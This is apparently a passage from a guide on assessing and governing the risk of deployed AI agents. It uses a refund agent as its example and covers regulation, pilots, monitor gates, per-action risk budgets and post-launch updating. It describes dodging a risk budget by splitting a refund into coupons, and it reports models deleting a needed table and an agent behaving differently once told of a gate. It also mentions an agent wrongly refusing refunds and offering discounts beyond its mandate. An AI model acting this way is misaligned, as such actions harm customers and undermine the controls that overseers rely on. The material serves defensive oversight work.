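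A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. They looked for support for that conclusion and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

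The decision record should contain the safety case, the limits and their dates, the challenger's objections and the answers to them, the restrictions, and the name of the person who accepted the risk. It should also define the agent's permitted use. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which data it may access, and when people must review or suspend it. The bank can state these boundaries in testable terms. Mayer Brown gives the example of a customer-service agent that may answer account questions and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds, or accept liability for claims.

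A precise record lets staff recognise a failure before it causes a loss. The OCC says a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If the refund agent started offering discounts to unhappy customers, the retailer should investigate even if they and the sales team were pleased.

Later reviewers also need the record to tell a bad decision from bad luck, because it shows what the retailer knew when it decided. If the retailer launched the agent without safeguards, it would have a 99.5% chance of getting through the first year without a runaway run, and the decision would then look sensible. A launch with every restriction might look careless if the retailer still lost $75,000.

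### People with no part in the decision

A limit in money covers what the retailer can lose, but some of the agent's mistakes harm customers and cost the retailer nothing. If the agent wrongly refuses 1% of refund requests, each worth $150, then 2,000 customers a year lose a total of $300,000, and the retailer pays out $300,000 less in refunds. The loss table would not include this harm, and the agent might even appear to save more than expected.

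The retailer should therefore set a separate limit on wrongful refusals, as it can for exposed records. If staff check 600 randomly chosen sessions and find no wrongful refusals, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.5%, or 1,000 customers a year. The retailer should also give every refused customer an easy way to reach a person, because customers know about mistakes that the tests didn't cover.

Outsiders may also bear part of the financial loss. If a runaway agent bankrupted the retailer, its owner would usually lose no more than their investment, and unpaid suppliers and employees would bear much of the rest. An owner who ignores these losses to others may accept more risk than everyone affected would accept together.

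The same gap exists between companies. Nagaraj and Lee show in a model that when a failure at one firm can spread to others, each firm spends too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to the other firms. The shortfall grows with the harm a firm can pass on. They see this as a reason for regulation, since no single firm has enough incentive to correct the shortfall.

Within one company, the judge can ask someone to speak for the people outside it. At the retailer, this could be the employee who handles complaints. That person can tell the judge how a wrongful refusal harms a customer who needed the money that week, but cannot consent to a risk on customers' behalf.

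### What outside rules ask for

As of December 2026, a deployer can comply with each of the main sets of rules without estimating its tail loss. US bank regulators have the longest experience with this kind of review. Their 2011 guidance told banks to validate and challenge their models, but not to calculate the tail loss from using each one. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had replaced that guidance.

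The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It is also unenforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of agents under the general expectations that apply to all their activities. In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

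The OCC's November framework covers agents but creates no new requirements. According to National Law Review, the framework has no mandatory scoring formula, and banks need not use it to assess themselves. A bank could still use an estimate of tail loss to explain why it gave one agent tighter controls than another.

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, whom the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if harm occurs, but it does not have to state a probability or a sum of money.

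The EU has postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Ordinary retail refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the retailer would not need the assessment. It could still use the assessment's questions to consider harm to outsiders, which its loss table omits.

Singapore's IMDA, in its voluntary framework for agentic AI, advises organisations to assess the likelihood and severity of harm before deployment, including what the agent can access and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It also advises them to limit the agent's permissions based on that assessment. Deployers can set these limits using a worst-case analysis, without a loss distribution.

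The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to asking for an estimate. Under its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), an organisation documents its risk tolerance and the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, though labels such as "unlikely" and "severe" would be enough. It then decides whether to deploy the system. NIST also began work on standards for agents in early 2026, focusing on security, identity and agents' ability to work together.

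### How organisations decide in practice

Few organisations publish their decisions about agents, so there is little evidence to draw on. Dayos, the software company in IMDA's case study, sorted its IT requests into risk tiers without estimating losses.

The US Office of Management and Budget published a fuller procedure for federal agencies in April 2025. Before an agency uses AI as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. Someone who did not develop the system must review it, and the person who accepts the risk must sign. The procedure does not require the agency to set a limit on tail loss in advance.

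Many companies seem to have had less than this. In a 2025 IBM study of organisations that had suffered data breaches, 63% either had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Organisations without a breach may do better, and the figure predates much of the current use of agents.

*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, cites unnamed sources who say the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC are questioning banks about AI agents. The agencies want to know what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and how they can shut an agent down. A bank could answer all of these questions about control without knowing what a failure would cost. Michael Woodbridge of the accounting firm Grant Thornton told Reuters that companies often adopt AI faster than they can put controls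 in place.

Strict examiners could also discourage careful trials. The FDIC has asked banks how its technology examinations can distinguish unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A bank would have evidence that its experiment was controlled if it could show its examiner a dated limit, a named judge and the challenger's objections.

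## Splitting the decision through pilots, change reviews and approval of single actions

A judge who approves a full year's use accepts all the risk at once, when the deployer knows least about the agent. The deployer can instead make several smaller commitments. In a pilot, the agent handles a small share of the work for a limited time, so it can do less damage while staff watch it. Records of past sessions can supply part of the evidence for reviewing later changes to the agent. Software can also approve or refuse single actions while the agent runs, using facts that nobody had at the hearing, such as the size of a payment.

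### Pilots and the value of waiting

A pilot is worth its cost if the result could change the decision and waiting for the result avoids a loss. The cost is mainly the savings the deployer postpones.

Suppose the retailer sends 5% of refund requests to the agent and has staff check every session. Its loss table includes a misread refund rule, with an expected loss of $40,000 a year. If the agent misreads the rule from the start, about 9% of its sessions go wrong. The pilot has about 27 sessions a day, so staff have a 92% chance of seeing an error on the first day. Staff would almost certainly find the fault within a week, and a pilot of that length would postpone about $16,000 of savings. Running the pilot for a month to find the same fault would postpone $71,000 of savings, more than the fault's expected annual loss.

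The pilot has to include the situation that causes the fault. If the agent goes wrong only on sale items, a pilot run in a week without sales won't reveal the fault.

Rare failures are much harder to find. A one-month pilot at 5% of traffic covers about 833 sessions. If none of them fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.36% by the 3/n rule, or 720 harmful sessions a year at full volume. A set of 3,000 clean tests would already give a tighter bound, though the pilot has the advantage of using real customers. The pilot would almost certainly not produce a runaway payment run, because at the estimated 0.5% a year, the chance of one in a month is about 1 in 2,400.

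A pilot is therefore more useful for limiting exposure than for measuring rare failures, and it limits exposure only if the agent's permissions are reduced too. Even when it receives fewer requests, the agent can send as many transfers a minute as its credential allows. For the pilot, the retailer could lower the daily limit on total payments to $5,000, which is enough for 27 refunds averaging $150.

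In a staged release, the deployer widens the agent's use as evidence builds up. The table assumes that every session is clean.

| Month | Share of requests | Clean sessions so far | Upper bound on failure rate | Harmful sessions next month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 833 | 0.36% | 15, at 25% of requests |
| 2 | 25% | 5,000 | 0.06% | 10, at full volume |
| 3 | 100% | 21,667 | 0.014% | 2, at full volume |

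If the retailer went straight to full volume after the first month, the same bound would allow 60 harmful sessions in the second month instead of 15.

However, if the true rate is the estimated 0.1%, there is a 57% chance of at least one error in the first month, so the retailer should decide beforehand how many errors would stop the release. At that rate, there is only about a 1% chance of four or more errors, so four would be a good reason to stop and revise the estimate.

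A live pilot also exposes customers to the risk the retailer is trying to assess. The agent could first draft its decisions while staff still send the refunds. This would reveal many ordinary errors without letting the agent pay any false claims, but it would not test how the agent behaves when a payment fails.

### Using old records to review a change

After launch, the deployer will want to change the agent, for example by adding a stricter safety rule. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to assess such a change from records of past sessions before it takes effect. In the paper's setup, a second model, called a monitor, scores each of the agent's actions for risk. Based on the score, a rule called a gate allows the action, stops the session, or refuses the action and lets the agent try something else.

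The method has five steps:

1. State the change, the value to give a stopped session, and the level of harm at which the change will fail.
2. Replay each recorded session under the new rule, without running the agent, up to the first action that the rule would treat differently.
3. Sort the sessions by what the new rule would do, as in the table below.
4. Rerun the sessions that would continue differently, or a random sample of them, from a saved copy of the moment at which they diverge.
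5. Combine the results and compare the upper bound on harm with the level set in step 1.

| Effect of the new rule | Example for the refund agent | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The session runs as before | No refund scores above the threshold | The recorded outcome |
| The session stops | The rule passes a risky refund to staff | Harm recorded before the stop, plus the value set for stopping |
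| The session continues differently | The agent meets a refusal and tries a smaller refund | A rerun |

Old records cannot show how many sessions of the last kind would lead to harm, because the agent was never refused in those records. At best, they give a range from none of these sessions to all of them.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a coding agent in a sandbox and counted a breach of a set security policy as harm. They recorded 7,200 sessions without a gate, then assessed two rules that block risky actions and let the agent retry. The first rule would have intervened in 14% of sessions and the second in 41%. A rule qualified if the harm rate was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks, each with 95% confidence.

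| Evidence | Harm under the first rule | Harm under the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old records alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Old records and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The researchers could not settle either decision from the records alone. With the reruns, they reached the same decisions as in the live test. This took half as many calls to the agent as the smallest live test that would have decided both cases. They worked out the size of that smallest test afterwards, and the comparison leaves out the resources used to collect the original records.

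Shortcuts gave misleading answers. If the researchers had treated every refusal as the end of the session, they would have estimated 24.45% harm under the first rule and approved it. That estimate leaves out the harm the agent does when it tries another way after a refusal.

The records must also show when harm happened. Suppose a rule would stop a session at its third action, and the record shows only that the session caused harm. The rule would have prevented harm at the fourth action but not at the second. In one test of a stopping rule, the researchers could certify that harm was at most 6.4% when the records included its timing, but only that it was at most 15.9% when they did not. Collecting more records without timing would not remove this uncertainty.

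Reruns can also give wrong results if the saved copy doesn't faithfully reproduce the original situation. Suppose 40% of sessions need a rerun, and the reruns could misstate the harm rate by up to five percentage points. The overall estimate could then be wrong by up to two points. If the true rate is only one point below the limit, no number of reruns can show that the change is acceptable. The retailer would struggle to make faithful copies, because it can save a customer's order and messages but has to simulate what the customer would write next.

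An approver should therefore ask for records of the inputs, risk score, harm and cost of every action, and for saved copies from just before risky actions. The deployer must set these up before anyone proposes a change. It also helps to collect records under the loosest rule that is still safe. For example, from sessions with a $500 cap, the retailer can work out what a $300 cap would have stopped, but not what the agent would have done with a $1,000 cap.

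The method assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent does not know about the new rule. When Zhao and colleagues announced a gate in the agent's prompt, the agent abandoned more sessions than the method had predicted from the old records. They used models from only one family, and the harm rates were far higher than a deployer would normally accept. At the refund agent's estimated rate, 7,200 sessions would include about seven harmful ones, which is enough to roughly compare ordinary errors but not to conclude anything about runaway payments.

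### Putting a price on each action

The deployer can divide the decision further, down to single actions. Just before the agent takes an action, software prices the action's risk and deducts that amount from a fixed reserve, or risk budget.

Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, sets the price by comparing the action with a safer substitute. The substitute for paying an invoice is a draft payment for someone to approve, and the substitute for deleting a table is a note proposing the deletion. The contract fixes these substitutes in advance, so nobody can choose one that makes an action look cheap. The price is

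c = max(0, ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the substitute)),

where ρ is a measure of risk. Chen mainly uses the entropic measure,

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[exp(γL)],

in which a higher γ gives more weight to large losses. Suppose γ is 0.001 per dollar, the substitute carries no risk, and 1% of payments are mistakes that lose the full amount. A $400 refund has an expected loss of $4 and a price of $4.91. A $20,000 transfer has an expected loss of $200 but a price of about $15,400, so one such transfer could use up most of a budget that would cover thousands of ordinary refunds.

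Expected shortfall can produce contradictory results when software recalculates it as events unfold. For example, the software might compare two plans for an agent's day by their average loss in the worst half of outcomes. The morning is equally likely to go well or badly.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| If the morning goes badly | Certain loss of $10,000 | 50% chance of losing $11,000 |
| If the morning goes well | No loss | 50% chance of losing $1,000 |
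| Risk judged at dawn | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Risk judged at noon after a bad morning | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Risk judged at noon after a good morning | $0 | $1,000 |

At dawn plan B looks safer, but at noon it looks riskier, however the morning went. A system that reserved $6,000 for plan B at dawn would need $11,000 after a bad morning. By then the agent might already have taken steps it could not reverse.

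Chen therefore requires a time-consistent measure. If one plan will look at least as risky as another in every later situation, it must look at least as risky now. The system can achieve this by calculating the risk in each noon situation and then applying the measure again to those figures, which gives $10,000 for plan A and $11,000 for plan B. Expected shortfall can still be suitable for a single decision about a whole year, where nobody recalculates it between actions.

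The software rarely has time to calculate an exact price, so it deducts a cautious upper estimate from the budget. If no estimate is below the true price, the true prices of the approved actions cannot add up to more than the budget. Chen doesn't claim that the agent will cause less harm overall, because an agent steered away from one action may do something worse that the prices do not cover.

*Insuring Every Action*, Chen's companion paper, aims for the stronger guarantee that actual losses will stay within the sums reserved for them. The chances of each reserve falling short must add up to no more than a chosen total, such as 5%. The refund agent takes two million consequential actions a year, so each reserve could have only a 1 in 40 million chance of falling short, which no practical set of tests could confirm. The retailer could instead reserve the full amount of every payment, which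 is always enough to replace the money, but the budget would then work like a daily limit on total payments.

The companion paper tests the idea on a simulated refund desk with five requests, including a routine return, a suspected fraud and an account deletion. The loss includes a penalty for wrongly refusing a customer, so a system that blocks everything does not score perfectly. In the table, freedom is the share of actions the agent could carry out, weighted by how serious they are.

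| Control | Freedom | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Risk budget of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Risk budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Risk budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Risk budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

With a budget of 700, the agent had slightly more freedom than under the fixed cap, and the loss was about half as large. The test used only five scripted requests, so it shows that the method can do better than a cap, but not how often it would.

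In a database test, the average loss rose abruptly once the budget was large enough to cover deleting a table. At a budget of 6,250, the agent never carried out a destructive action and lost $227 on average. At 6,500, it deleted a table in 53% of runs and lost $947 on average. A deployer that increases a budget gradually could cross such a threshold without noticing, so it should find out how much budget the most destructive action requires before setting a limit. A deployer also cannot copy a suitable budget from one setting to another, because the amount needed to release half of the agent's authority was 289 at the refund desk and 6,457 for the database.

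The researcher also ran three language models on two live database tasks, five times each. With a budget of 500, the system prevented the loss in all 30 runs. This was bound to happen if the software worked, because the harmful actions were priced far above 500. With a budget of 6,500, the outcome depended on the model. Two models deleted a needed table every time, and the third did so in two of five runs. After a refusal, the models made between 1 and 2.4 further priced attempts on average.

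People can try to avoid the charge by splitting an action. In one test, a $500 refund had a price of 675, but ten $50 coupons had a price of zero because each was under the cap for small payments. Pricing each customer's running total, E, at 1.5 × max(E − $50, 0) fixes this. The first coupon then has a price of zero and the other nine are priced at 75 each, for a total of 675. With a budget of 500, the agent could still issue seven coupons before the next one exceeded the budget, so the system also prices the whole set before releasing any of it. That works only if the system identifies the coupons as one set, and a customer with several accounts could still avoid the charge.

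Xu and colleagues propose a similar running calculation for insurance, in which the premium rises or falls during a session as the agent uses its tools. Their system alerts staff only if the session looks risky and the current action is hard to reverse, so an agent that is only reading does not trigger an alert.

### Updating the estimate after launch

Once the agent is running, the deployer can revise its estimate as results come in. Banerjee and Raju propose an automatic method for this. Their system, CENTRY, cannot see inside the agent, so it infers from the agent's behaviour how much risk comes from its data, its hardware and its model. It starts with a belief about each, based on facts such as where the data came from and how robust the model is. It then repeats a cycle:

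1. Predict the next interaction, meaning what the agent will receive and what it will do.
2. Measure the surprise, −ln(p), where p is the probability the system gave to what actually happened. An interaction with a predicted probability of 50% scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% scores 4.6.
3. Infer which of the three sources best explains what the agent has done so far, and update the risk rating of each.
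4. If a rating is above its limit, restrict the agent, for example by requiring human approval or switching to a safer model.
5. Adjust the prediction model and the rules for restricting the agent, then start again.

Surprise alone does not indicate risk. A rush of unusual requests after a product recall might be harmless, while a false refund of $150 could look ordinary. The retailer still needs staff to check a random sample of sessions, including those that look normal.

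Banerjee and Raju prove that all three risks will stay within their limits with a chosen probability, but only if the system accurately estimates the chance of a breach and there is always a restriction that works. The first condition is very hard to meet. Suppose the retailer wants to be 95% sure of staying within the limits for 30 days, with one check a day. If it divides the remaining 5% equally among the three risks and 30 days, each risk may have only a 0.05 ÷ (3 × 30), or about 0.06%, chance of a breach on any day. Confirming this from experience would take about 5,400 days without a breach, or nearly 15 years.

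The researchers illustrate the method with invented numbers and suggest how to validate it. One test is to deliberately damage a single component, such as the data, and check that its rating rises while the others stay about the same. They also recommend treating the system's explanation of an incident as provisional until other evidence supports it, so that the system doesn't learn from its own guesses.

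A small retailer can update its loss table by hand. Suppose its estimate of one ordinary error in 1,000 sessions comes from three errors in 3,000 test sessions, and the pilot then produces four errors in 833 sessions. If the retailer weights every session equally, the new rate is 7 ÷ 3,833, or 0.18%, and expected losses from ordinary errors rise from $24,000 to about $44,000 a year. If the tests were less realistic than the pilot, the retailer should give them less weight, which would raise the estimate further.

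Years without a runaway payment run would only slightly lower the retailer's estimate of the risk. The five people it asked gave yearly chances averaging 0.5%. If each was equally likely to be right at the start, one year without a runaway run would lower the average to 0.496%, and ten such years would lower it to 0.46%. A runaway run in the first year would raise it to 1.2%, because the most pessimistic answer would become much more credible. The retailer could learn more by recording how the agent handles each dropped connection, since a repeated payment that someone catches in time would be evidence about the cause.

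### Events that should reopen the decision

Gradual updating works only while the retailer is observing the same agent doing the same job. After some changes to the agent or its job, the retailer has to go back to the earlier steps.

| Event | What becomes out of date | What the retailer should redo |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces or updates the model | Test results and session records | The tests, including simulated connection drops |
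| The agent gets a new tool or credential | The list of what it can damage | The worst-case analysis and the loss table |
| The agent gets more sessions, a higher cap or a new group of customers | The yearly frequencies or the ceiling | The loss table and the check against the limits |
| Errors exceed the number set in advance | The estimated failure rate | The estimate, before any wider release |
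| A runaway run starts, even if someone stops it | The judged probability | The estimate and the test of the alarm |

Switching to a new model has the widest effect. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 recorded sessions with a new model, it reproduced none of them, so the old records could not show how any of those sessions would turn out with the new model. The original model reproduced every session when given the same inputs and random seeds.

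A vendor may also update a model without changing its name. The retailer could watch for this by running a fixed set of old requests every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Many commercial models answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so the retailer should look for a shift in the overall pattern, such as a rise in the share of refunds approved.

Wider reach is easier to overlook because it often comes in small steps. Suppose the retailer raises the cap on each transfer by 25% ten times. The cap grows from $500 to about $4,700, and the agent could then send up to about $700,000 before the alarm stops it, instead of $75,000. The daily limit would hold the loss below that, but staff who want larger refunds will probably ask to raise that limit too. Each request might look too small for a hearing. The retailer should compare every proposed change with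 the version the judge originally approved, and hold a new hearing once the changes together exceed a margin set in the decision record.
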